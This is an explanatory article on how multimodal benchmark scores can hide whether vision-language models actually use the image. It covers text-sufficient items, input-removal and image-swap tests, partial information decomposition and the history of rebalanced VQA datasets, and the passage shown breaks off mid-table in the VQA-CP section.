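# Modality bias and redundancy in multimodal benchmarks: why a high score may not show that a model used both inputs

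## What a multimodal test is meant to show

A multimodal benchmark is a set of test questions that give an AI model two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, images, video or audio. The inputs are usually an image and a written question about it, as in visual question answering (VQA), the best-known multimodal task. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Developers publish the share of questions their model answered correctly. A model can reach many of the right answers from one input alone, so a high score often doesn't show that it combined the image with the question, although readers tend to take it as a sign that it did.

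### From a picture and a question to a score

Most vision-language models join an image network, called a vision encoder, to a language model. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then refines these lists by relating the squares to one another. The refined lists are called visual tokens. A small connecting network converts them into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence (Lan, Walter and colleagues, *Seeing without Looking*, 2026) and writes its answer one token at a time. Some newer models, including Gemma4-12B and Inkling, have no separate encoder, according to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026).

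The language model is usually trained first. The Qwen team at Alibaba, for instance, built its Qwen3-VL models on its existing text models and adjusted only the connecting network in the first stage of training (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model therefore starts with many facts and language patterns that it can use without a picture. This design doesn't force answers to depend on the visual tokens. The network can give those tokens in the sequence a lot of weight or very little.

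An item in a benchmark is a question together with its picture, its correct answer and any answer options. The items in POPE, a widely used test of object hallucination (when a model reports objects that are not in the picture), are about as simple as possible, each with one photograph and a question about whether a certain object is in it. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes three sets of 3,000 such questions. In each set, half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a model that guesses at random will score about 50%. This is the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

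In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) told their models to output only a single letter, which makes answers easy to score but doesn't show how a model chose them. Longer answers would not necessarily show this either. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without providing the images. The models often described pictures that did not exist, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from those that models write when given a real picture.

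When a model correctly answers a question that comes with an image, people usually infer that it used the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 benchmarks and identified the assumption behind this inference, which is that a correct answer requires understanding the image. That assumption holds for some items but not others.

### Four kinds of item

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people needed both the picture and the question to answer benchmark items. They drew 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ScienceQA (science questions), MMMU (college-level questions from many subjects) and SEED-Bench (general questions about images). They kept only items that most of their annotators could answer with everything in view. Then they hid either the picture or the question, and had five people answer each item in each condition. If at least three of the five chose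 correctly, they counted the remaining input as sufficient. The answer options stayed visible throughout, which matters because a short list of options can narrow the possibilities a great deal.

A text-sufficient item is one that somebody can answer from the text alone, including the answer options. One SEED-Bench question is about the colour of the sidewalk in a photograph, and the options are blue, green, grey and brown. Most sidewalks are grey, so somebody could guess the correct answer, grey, without seeing the photograph. The photograph without the question is much less useful, because it also shows green plants and blue clothing and the question could be about any of these objects. According to Yuan and colleagues, text-sufficient items arise when the wording or the options leave only one plausible answer, or when the question is about a fact that the language model already has.

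An image-sufficient item can be answered without the question. For example, one ScienceQA item shows a brightly coloured kite and asks which property matches "this object", colourful or sticky. Nobody can tell from the text what the object is, but anyone who sees the kite and the two options can pick "colourful" without reading the question.

A redundant item can be answered from either input alone. One ScienceQA item asks for the capital of Wyoming, with Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne as the options, and includes a map on which Wyoming is dark green. A reader who knows the state capitals can choose Cheyenne without looking at the map. A reader who sees the map and the options but not the question can work out that the options are state capitals and match Cheyenne to the dark green state.

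The remaining items are synergistic, meaning that answering them requires combining the inputs. For example, a SEED-Bench question asks for the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. The text does not give the colour, and the photograph shows a purple chair, a blue couch and various yellow things, so nobody could tell from it alone which object the question is about. This item resembles the sidewalk question, which also asks for the colour of an object in a photograph, but chairs, unlike sidewalks, have no usual colour.

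By these definitions, a redundant item is both text-sufficient and image-sufficient. Zhang and colleagues use the narrower labels "textual-dominant" for items where only the text is enough and "visual-dominant" for items where only the image is enough.

The labels are not clear-cut. Annotators agreed only moderately when one input was missing, and whether one input is enough depends on what the person answering knows. Another of the redundant items, from MMMU, asks which pest is damaging a rose bud. Its text is enough only for someone who knows that aphids are common on roses. Similarly, a language model may easily answer an item that most people can't answer without the picture if it has learned more facts, or more of the benchmark's patterns, than they have.

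### Item, model and score

Suppose two models answer the Wyoming question. One recalls the capital from the name of the state and would give the same answer with any map. The other finds the dark green state on the map and matches it to a city. Both answer Cheyenne and get the mark.

Discussions of benchmarks often conflate the evidence a question needs, the inputs a model's answer depends on, and the score. The evidence needed is a property of the item, and here either input is enough. Cross-modal reliance, the degree to which an answer depends on each input and on their combination, is a property of the model. The score depends on both the model and the item. It records that this model chose the right letter on this item, so the two models get the same score even though their reliance is very different.

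The Wyoming item is redundant, but that does not mean a model ignored the map, since the second model did use it. Similarly, a photograph that shows a sidewalk is not evidence that a model looked at the sidewalk. Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. One MMMU item asks which numbered point on a graph of a nerve impulse marks the resting potential, and it requires both the question and the graph. A model that reads charts badly will fail it, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such failures as evidence about what the item needs.

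In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about whole benchmarks. They argue that dependence on an input is a function of both the data and the model, so they took the majority answer of three models to reduce the influence of any one. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers a question about the layers of the Earth after the researchers have replaced the diagram with one of a brain. The text and options were evidently enough for that model, but the swap alone does not show whether the model used the correct diagram when it was given it.

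A correct answer to a synergistic item, which can't be answered from any single input, is better evidence that a model used both inputs. But one correct answer may be luck, so a model needs to score well above chance on many such items to support that conclusion.

### Two meanings of redundancy

This literature uses "redundancy" in two senses. The Wyoming item is redundant across inputs because the text and the picture each lead to the answer. In within-image redundancy, one picture contains several cues to the same answer, so losing one changes little.

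Lan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. The model may still answer yes after the researchers have blacked out the glove. The rest of the scene, such as a bat or a player in uniform, could be enough to suggest one. The question alone would not be enough, since POPE balances its yes and no answers, and the models that Lan and colleagues tested fell to near chance level without an image.

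Both kinds of redundancy can leave a model's answer unchanged when part of the evidence is removed, but they call for different conclusions. With redundancy across inputs, the model may not have used the picture, whereas with redundancy inside the picture, it may depend heavily on the picture but not on the part that shows the glove. The second case is still a problem for a test of whether models check for the object itself, but it doesn't mean the model ignored the picture.

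### Language priors, modality bias and removal tests

A language prior is the tendency of some answers to be likely given the wording of a question alone, such as "grey" for the color of a sidewalk. Researchers also use the term for a model's use of that tendency. Priors come from a model's training text and are mostly useful, since they make up a large part of what people call general knowledge. They cause errors when the picture shows something unusual. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) showed models an image in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum and asked what he had written. Most of the models replied 114, the correct answer to the sum. When the prior and the picture agree, a model that relies on the prior answers correctly, so its reliance goes unnoticed. Priors also differ between models. Ma and colleagues found that agreement on these default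 answers fell below 80%, so a question that misleads one model may not mislead another.

Modality bias is a broader term for a model's systematic over-reliance on one input when it should weigh or combine several. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that language usually dominates. But *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pictures, sounds and text that contradicted one another, and most of the models followed the picture more often than anything else. A model that answers the Wyoming question from the text has not shown a bias, because the text was enough. If a model still answers "grey" when the sidewalk in the photograph is plainly red, it has at least made the kind of error that the term describes.

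The obvious way to test whether a model relies on an input is input removal, which means taking away or blanking that input and measuring the change in the answer or the score. Accuracy on a visual benchmark when the model gets no image is called blind accuracy, and it should be compared with chance, not zero. Zheng and colleagues ran a close variant on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, by replacing each picture with an all-white one. A small Qwen model scored 48.32% with the real pictures and 34.91% with the white ones, where guessing would give about 25%. So the pictures helped, but the text alone also let the model score above chance.

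Researchers remove an input in several ways. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, describes one run without the image and another without the question. Madaan and colleagues prefer to swap in a picture or question from another item because, they argue, a blank input is unlike anything a model normally receives and may cause erratic behaviour. A swapped picture is a more normal input, but it can mislead in ways that a blank one cannot.

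### Who depends on the inference

Developers use these scores to compare models, and the gaps at the top are small. In the 1 September 2026 ranking on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) page, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64%, and the third-place model was 1.33 percentage points behind. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both at 89%. If even a modest share of the items are text-sufficient, a one-point gap could come from better recall of facts rather than better vision.

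Researchers who claim to have reduced hallucination also rely on the inference that a higher score shows better use of the image. *SAKED* (2026) supports a new way of generating answers with the highest average score on POPE among the methods it compares, and *One Token, Two Fates* (2026) cites POPE accuracy as part of its evidence. These gains may well reflect better use of the image, but a model that says yes too often can also score higher on a yes-or-no test like POPE by saying no more often, without using the image any better.

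This matters most in medicine, where a hospital may have to judge a system partly by its published scores. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back for testing, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model was trained on the benchmark's own style of question, the result does not prove that commercial systems get their scores in the same way. But a hospital choosing by rank on that benchmark would have picked a system that cannot process X-rays.

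## Why scores and input removal can leave reliance undetermined

Removing an input does not always show how much a model relies on it. Two models can match each other's scores both with and without images, yet rely on the images to very different degrees. Information theory explains why by separating what each input contributes to an answer from what the two inputs share.

### Dividing up the information about an answer

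Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question with four equally likely options has two. If V is the image, T the text and Y the correct answer, the mutual information I(V;Y) is how many bits of uncertainty about the answer the image removes on average. I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the text, and I(V,T;Y) for the image and text together.

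Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the combined information into four parts, a method called partial information decomposition (PID). Redundant information, R, is available from either input alone. Unique information is available from only one input, so it has two parts, U_v for the image and U_t for the text. Synergistic information, S, is available only from the combination. The parts add up as follows:

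I(V;Y) = R + U_v

I(T;Y) = R + U_t

I(V,T;Y) = R + U_v + U_t + S

In the simplest examples, the answer is yes or no with equal probability, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the image and the text each give the answer. Either one alone removes the whole bit, and together they can't remove more, so all three quantities on the left equal 1. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U_t + S = 0, and since no part can be negative, both are zero. Subtracting the second from the third shows that U_v is also zero. All of the information is therefore redundant (R = 1).

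Now suppose the text gives the answer and the image is unrelated to the answer. Then I(V;Y) = 0, so R and U_v are zero, and the whole bit is unique to the text (U_t = 1).

The last case is Y = V xor T, where the answer is yes if the image bit and the text bit differ and no if they match. Questions about a picture of a lamp work like this if the lamp is on half the time and the question is equally often "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?". A person who has both the picture and the question knows the answer, but can only guess with just one of them. I(V;Y) and I(T;Y) are zero while I(V,T;Y) is 1, so all of the information is synergistic (S = 1).

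Most data mix several kinds of information, and the equations cannot determine how much of each is present. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Quantifying unique information* that there are three equations and four unknowns. Take answers that consist of a colour and a size, each worth one bit. In one dataset, the image gives the colour and the text gives the size. In another, both inputs give the colour, and the size follows the lamp pattern, so working it out requires both inputs. In both datasets, each input provides one bit and the pair provides two. But the first dataset has only unique information (U_v = U_t = 1), while the second has only redundancy and synergy (R = S = 1). The three measurements determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, which is zero in both datasets, but not the amount of either.

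Separating such cases requires a further definition. Williams and Beer calculated redundancy, R, by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about each possible answer, then averaging across answers. This gives one bit of redundancy for the first dataset, even though the image and the text provide different facts. Bertschinger and colleagues judged this measure seriously flawed. Under their definition, the image has unique information if a person could make some decision better with the image than with the text. To calculate this unique information, U_v, they hold fixed how each input separately relates to the answer, consider every way the two inputs could then relate to each other, and take the smallest amount of information that the image adds to the text. Under this measure, testing each input alone can never establish whether a dataset contains synergy.

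The definition remains a matter of choice because, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes, the basic axioms do not single out one measure. For three or more inputs, such as the frames, sound and question of a video task, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that some properties researchers want in a decomposition contradict one another.

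The argument about input removal doesn't depend on that choice. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

I(V,T;Y) − I(T;Y) = U_v + S.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) state the same identity in *How Vision Becomes Language*. The left side, usually written I(V;Y|T), is the information the image adds for a reader who already has the text. An ideal reader loses this information when the image is removed. It does not include R, so when each input gives the answer on its own, this reader loses nothing if only one of them is removed.

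Y can also stand for a model's answer instead of the correct one, in which case the decomposition describes the model rather than the data. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied it this way to 26 models in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. The two descriptions can differ because a model can use either input when the data are redundant.

### Two models with the same scores

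Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with four options each. For 400 items, the text is enough, but the image also shows the answer. The other 600 need the image. Models A and B both answer the first 400 correctly with or without the image. Of the other 600, each model gets 400 right with the image and 150 right by chance without it. So both score 80% with images and 55% without.

On the 400 text-sufficient items, however, model A ignores the image and answers from the text. Model B reads the image and uses the text only when there is no image, so removing the image makes B behave like A. More items of the same kind would not help distinguish the models, since A and B score the same as each other both with and without the image. Removing the text might not help either, because A may be able to read the image when there is no text.

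A and B give different answers when the image is replaced with one in which a different option is correct and the question stays the same. If the sidewalk in the new photograph is blue, A still answers grey and B answers blue. In the table below, the first number in each sum is for the 400 text-sufficient items and the second is for the other 600.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 400 + 400 (80%) | 400 + 400 (80%) |
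| No images | 400 + 150 (55%) | 400 + 150 (55%) |
| Images changed so that another option is correct | 0 + 400 (40%) | 400 + 400 (80%) |

This test requires an image that changes the correct answer, so it can't be used for questions about fixed facts, such as the capital of Wyoming.

The drop in score when images are removed also understates how often both models used them. Suppose a model worked out some of the 600 answers from the images and guessed the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. To get 400 right, it must have worked out about 333. On that assumption, A took about 333 answers from images and B about 733, yet each lost only 250 correct answers without the images.

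Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, answered yes to every question, so none of its correct answers changed. Three other vision-language models changed between 48% and 54% of their correct answers, so they were clearly using the X-rays. The answers that stayed the same are harder to explain, since a model may have ignored both X-rays or read the first one correctly and misread the second.

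A changed answer doesn't by itself show that a model responded to the finding in an X-ray. As a check, Lotfinia and colleagues also swapped in X-rays from other patients for which the correct answer was the same. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of the answers it had originally got right when the swap changed the correct answer, and 13.6% when it didn't. So its answers depended somewhat on which X-ray it got, but hardly at all on whether the X-ray showed the finding.

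### What a small drop can mean

If a score barely falls without the images, the model may be ignoring them, the text may be enough to answer most of the items, or both. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that when there are few possible answers, a model may give the same answer without the image by chance.

A small drop in accuracy can also result from large effects that cancel out. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), a study of medical models, compares answers given with the correct image and answers given with a replacement. It separates the share of items that a model gets right only with the correct image (the visual-benefit rate) from the share it gets right only with the replacement (the visual-harm rate). The difference in accuracy is the first rate minus the second. If the rates were 20% and 18%, accuracy would differ by only two points,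 even though switching the image would change whether the model was right on 38% of the items.

Removing an input can even raise the score. *PURE* (2026), a benchmark in which models match listings using their images and titles, reports results for ten models with each input removed in turn. On questions that required applying a rule, removing the images lowered mean accuracy by 17.5 points, but removing the titles raised it by 8.2 points, and all ten models improved. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the titles as without them, because it could ignore them. These models evidently relied on the titles in a way that hurt their answers, so measuring that reliance by the drop in accuracy would give a negative number.

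### What a large drop can mean

A large drop in accuracy when an input is removed is usually good evidence that the questions require that input. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that the accuracy of open models collapsed when they got the benchmark's generated questions without images, and concluded that phrasing and memorised knowledge are not enough to answer them. That is reasonable, at least for models like the ones it tested. The drop is weaker evidence of how well the models use their images, since accuracy may also fall because a question without its image is an unfamiliar input.

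de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, found clear cases of this. They gave vision-language models frames from a driving simulator and asked for an action, such as slowing down or stopping. With a plain grey image in place of the road, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as it had for the real frame 90% of the time. With no image at all, it did so only 10% of the time. Somebody who had only removed the image would have concluded that SmolVLM depended heavily on the road ahead, but it mostly depended on having an image of some kind.

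Two larger models in the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and MiniCPM-V-4.5, chose to stop for every blank image, every image of random noise and every prompt with no image. On real frames, Qwen stopped when the vehicle in front was close (a median of 5.0 metres) and slowed down when it was further away (26.8 metres). MiniCPM chose to slow down on 142 of the 144 real frames, with no reliable relation to the distance. Removing the image changed MiniCPM's action on every frame but Qwen's on only about 60% of them, because Qwen was already stopping on the rest. A removal test would rank MiniCPM as more dependent on the image, although only Qwen's actions followed the distance to the vehicle in front.

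Refusals cause a similar problem. Without the X-ray, the Gemma-4-26B model in Lotfinia and colleagues' study refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present. Refusing was right, but if a researcher marks refusals as wrong, the model's score falls to zero and it appears to depend completely on the image. *To See or To Please* (2026) notes the same effect in a measure that compares the probabilities of a model's possible responses with and without the image, because an honest refusal changes those probabilities a great deal.

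A model's default answer also affects how far its score drops when the X-ray is replaced. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used the X-rays answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding. They kept their correct "no" answers and lost all their correct "yes" answers. The drop in their scores therefore depended partly on how many of the correct answers were no, which has nothing to do with how the models read X-rays.

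### What to put in place of the image

Researchers can guard against some of these errors by comparing several replacements. Leaving the image out removes both its content and the visual tokens that normally carry it. An all-black or all-white image removes the content but keeps the tokens, which is why *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses a black frame. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that patches that look empty to people can carry information for a network, depending on its training. Other fillers, including zeros, random vectors and repeated whitespace, appear in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026).

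Mismatched photographs can disrupt answers more than blank images do. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models rated words for qualities such as concreteness. Their errors were generally larger when they were given a photograph that belonged to a different word than when they were given a white image or no image.

The choice of replacement can change the result completely. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports the accuracy of several models on a task about possessive words, under three of these conditions:

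| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |

A model's accuracy without the original image can depend on how that image is removed or replaced. Ovis2-8B got almost half of the items right with no image and none right with an empty one. GPT-4o did well in both of those conditions and badly with an unrelated image, while Llama-4-Scout did best with the unrelated image.

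Comparing results across conditions is more informative than looking at any one condition. If a score falls when there is no image but stays about the same with a blank one, the model is probably reacting to the missing image tokens. If the score falls by a similar amount with no image, a blank image and noise, the lost content is a more likely cause, although a model with a default answer for all three would produce the same pattern. A much lower score with a mismatched photograph than with no image suggests that the model processes what the photograph shows.

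Giving a model the same image twice also helps, because it shows how often the model's action changes when the input doesn't. Kimi-K3, another model that de Curtò and colleagues tested, changed its action on 77% of frames when they replaced the road with a blank image, but it also changed its action on 79% of frames when it got the identical image again. The 77% alone therefore doesn't show that the model depended on the road.

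Even all of these controls together would not reliably separate models A and B. When the image is missing, blank or noise, it gives B no useful information, so B answers the 400 text-sufficient items from the text, as A does. A mismatched photograph would separate the models only on items where it happened to point to another option.

### Why training does not settle the matter

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training penalty for ignoring images can be close to zero. Training may therefore not eliminate this behavior.

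During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct one, so confident correct answers bring the loss down. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains when the model has both inputs, written H(Y|V,T). A model that ignores the image can do no better than to learn how likely each answer is given the text, and its loss is then H(Y|T). Ahmed and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the difference between the two is

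H(Y|T) − H(Y|V,T) = I(V;Y|T).

This is again U_v + S, the amount an ideal reader loses when the image is removed. When the text nearly determines the answer, U_v + S is close to zero, so a model that ignores every image has almost the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind will not change that.

The proposition is exact, but it rests on idealised assumptions. The loss is averaged over the whole data distribution, not a finite training set, and the model has to be flexible enough to represent any pattern of answers. The proposition also describes only which models have a low loss. Ahmed and colleagues say it does not show that training selects a model that ignores images. They think training tends to do so, because the language model can already predict many answers from its earlier training on text, which leaves little error for the visual side to learn from. This is plausible,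 but it isn't part of the proof.

Proposition 2 is about inputs that never occur in training. If every training question comes with an image that it is about, the loss does not depend on what the model does with a missing or unrelated image. This follows directly from how the loss works, but it does not apply to training data that includes text-only questions. Ahmed and colleagues then hypothesize that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question, and so answers roughly as if it had the most likely one. The claim about the loss alone is a problem for removal tests, because a model's answers without an image may reflect behaviour that training never shaped. In that case, the drop in its score does not estimate I(V;Y|T).

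To check how often the text nearly determines the answer, Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks with the images removed. At least one model answered correctly on 2,190 questions, a share of 0.461. Guessing can raise this share because five models have five chances to guess each answer. The share was 0.610 on multiple-choice questions and 0.862 on yes-or-no questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached 0.699 and 0.969, respectively. Open-ended questions are more informative because guessing rarely works on them, and the share there was only 0.175. The benchmark questions may also differ from the data that the models learned from, and Ahmed and colleagues do not treat the counts as estimates of I(V;Y|T).

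The effect of having the image also varied by benchmark. It raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, and by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The argument's premise may be close to true for questions like those in MedXpertQA-MM, but it is false for questions like those in DocVQA.

### When many training questions need the image

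Suppose the training data resemble the 1,000-item benchmark, so that on 60% of the questions the text leaves four equally likely options and the image determines which is correct. Ignoring the image adds 2 bits of loss on each of those questions, or 1.2 bits per question on average, so a model that ignored every image would be far from the lowest loss. If only 2% of the questions were like this, the average increase would be 0.04 bits. Proposition 1 is therefore a reason to worry about models that ignore every image only if the training data contain few questions that need the image.

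However, the loss is an average over questions, and the penalty comes entirely from the questions that need the image. Model A reads the image on those. On the rest, the text determines the answer, so A and B give the same correct answers and have the same loss. Adding more questions that need the image will push a model to learn to read images, but it doesn't directly push it to read them when the text is enough.

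In practice the text rarely determines an answer completely. If 95% of the sidewalks in the training photographs are grey and the rest are red, a model that ignores the image has an extra loss of about 0.29 bits per sidewalk question. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model that uses the image would have the lower loss. But the incentive to use it is about a seventh of what it would be with four equally likely colours.

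Some evidence suggests that learning to read images on one set of questions carries over to others. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* reports that when a small model was trained further with rewards for correct answers to questions that need the image, its accuracy also rose on a separate set of questions that the reward had not covered. Xiu and colleagues tracked the training of the LLaVA-1.5 model family and found that it learned to combine its inputs mainly during ordinary training on questions about images. Both results count against the idea that normal training teaches models to ignore images in general, but neither shows what these models do when the text alone is enough to answer.

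Ahmed and colleagues' training experiments support Proposition 2 more than Proposition 1. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions paired with the correct images, including many about documents and signs. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the share of blank or wrong images it treated as correct also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%. A model can therefore get better at answering questions about the right images even if it rarely detects the wrong ones.

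They propose two remedies. One is an extra loss term that rewards a model for assigning the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with other images. Their Theorem 1 proves that a model that ignores every image can't minimise the combined loss, as long as the image carries some information that the text does not. This doesn't rule out Model A, which uses the image on 600 of the 1,000 items. The theorem also covers a version of the term that had little effect when they tried it, and their main experiments use a different version.

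The other remedy, which was much more effective, paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained the model to decline in all but the first case. The share of blank or wrong images that the model accepted fell to 6.1%, but it also declined to answer 22.2% of the questions that came with the correct image. This training makes the right response to a text-sufficient question depend on the image too, so a model that answers such questions from the text alone, as model A does, no longer gets the lowest loss.

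## Answer statistics and rebalanced datasets in visual question answering

As soon as researchers had a large dataset to train models on, they found that the models could answer many questions about pictures without the pictures. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the dataset now called VQA v1 from 204,721 photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions about each photograph, and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of those ten people gave it, and part marks if one or two did.

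The instructions told the question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot and to ask only questions that required the image to answer. To see how well the instructions had worked, Agrawal and colleagues trained some models on the questions alone and asked people to answer without seeing the photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Who or what answers | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
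|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the question's first words | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Best question-only model | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| The same model with the image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People without the image | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

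Adding the image raised the model's score by about 7 points overall, but by only 2 points on yes-or-no questions. The question-only model scored almost 10 points higher than the people who had no photograph. People know that fire hydrants are often red, but only the model had learned, from several hundred thousand answered questions, which answers are common in this dataset.

### Why the answers were so predictable

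The skew is obvious when questions are grouped by their first few words, which researchers call the question type. In VQA v1, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many", according to *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016). A model that answers yes to all questions starting with "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question.

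Many of the yes answers arise because the workers were looking at the photograph when they wrote their questions, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. Researchers call this visual priming bias. In VQA v1, for example, the answer to questions that start with "Is there a clock" is yes 98% of the time.

It also helps explain why telling the workers to ask questions that need the image didn't solve the problem. Someone who has never seen the dataset needs the picture to know whether it shows a clock tower, but a model that has learned the usual answers to such questions can do very well without it.

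In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) found the same weakness in Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question. They built a simple network that takes an image, a question and one candidate answer and estimates whether the three belong together, then trained versions of it with some inputs missing. The full version scored 67.1%, a record at the time. The version without the image scored 58.5%, better than an earlier published system that was given the image (55.6%). The version with only the answer options scored 52.9%, about twice the chance level.

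Jabri and colleagues reported the 58.5% for Visual7W. For the VQA dataset, they reported only the full version's accuracy, which was 65.2%. On Visual7W, the image helped much more with some kinds of question than with others. It raised accuracy from 63% to 77% on questions about what somebody was doing, but only from 55% to 56% on counting questions.

They also trained the image-free version on VQA and tested it on Visual7W, where its score fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over chance. Some of that loss may come from differences in how the two datasets phrase their questions and options, but the drop suggests that much of the image-free score came from patterns specific to one dataset rather than general knowledge about the world.

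### A second picture for every question

These priors would remain even if each answer were equally common across the whole dataset, because a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with yes. The answers have to vary for each question, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph for every question in VQA v1, similar to the first but with a different answer.

An image network first found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker saw these 24 along with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the picture shows a woman. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common reply became its correct answer.

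This didn't always work. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 photographs was suitable. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar pictures didn't contain it. In other cases the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. Some of the strongest priors stayed in the dataset because the photographs contained too few exceptions. For about 9% of questions, the ten new workers settled on the same answer as before, even though the first worker had chosen the photograph to change it.

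The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how varied they are, rose by 56% on average. When the same question is paired with two pictures, a question-only model must give the same answer for both, so it can get at most one right if the correct answers differ. It could still get every unpaired question right. Its highest possible accuracy is between 55% and 60%, based on the counts that Goyal and colleagues give for the training set.

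The next table shows how existing models performed. The third column gives results for models trained on a balanced training set about the same size as the original.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Basic model with image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
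| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition, lost about 6 points on the rebalanced test, and the question-only model lost about 7. One would expect such similar losses if the models with images had been getting a good part of their scores from the same priors. But the new pictures may also be harder to interpret, since workers chose them from near-matches of the originals, so priors may not explain the whole drop.

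After training on the full balanced set, MCB nearly regained its old score. Its lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16, which is a better sign of progress than the score. But much of the prior remained, since the question-only model still scored 43.01%, while always answering yes would have scored 24.04%. Even after balanced training, HieCoAtt answered correctly for both pictures in a pair only 17.7% of the time.

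### Changing the answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakened the priors, but those that remained were the same in the training and test sets, so a model could still raise its score by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data so that the priors differed between the two sets. They did this for both VQA datasets and called the results VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

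The VQA-CP procedure groups questions that share both a question type and an answer, then assigns each whole group to either training or test. For "how many" questions, a random split would keep the proportion of each answer about the same in both sets, while VQA-CP might put the "2" and "3" groups in training and the "1" and "4" groups in test.

| Answer | Questions | Random split (training / test) | VQA-CP split (training / test) |
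|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 | 240 / 120 | 360 / 0 |
| 3 | 240 | 160 / 80 | 240 / 0 |
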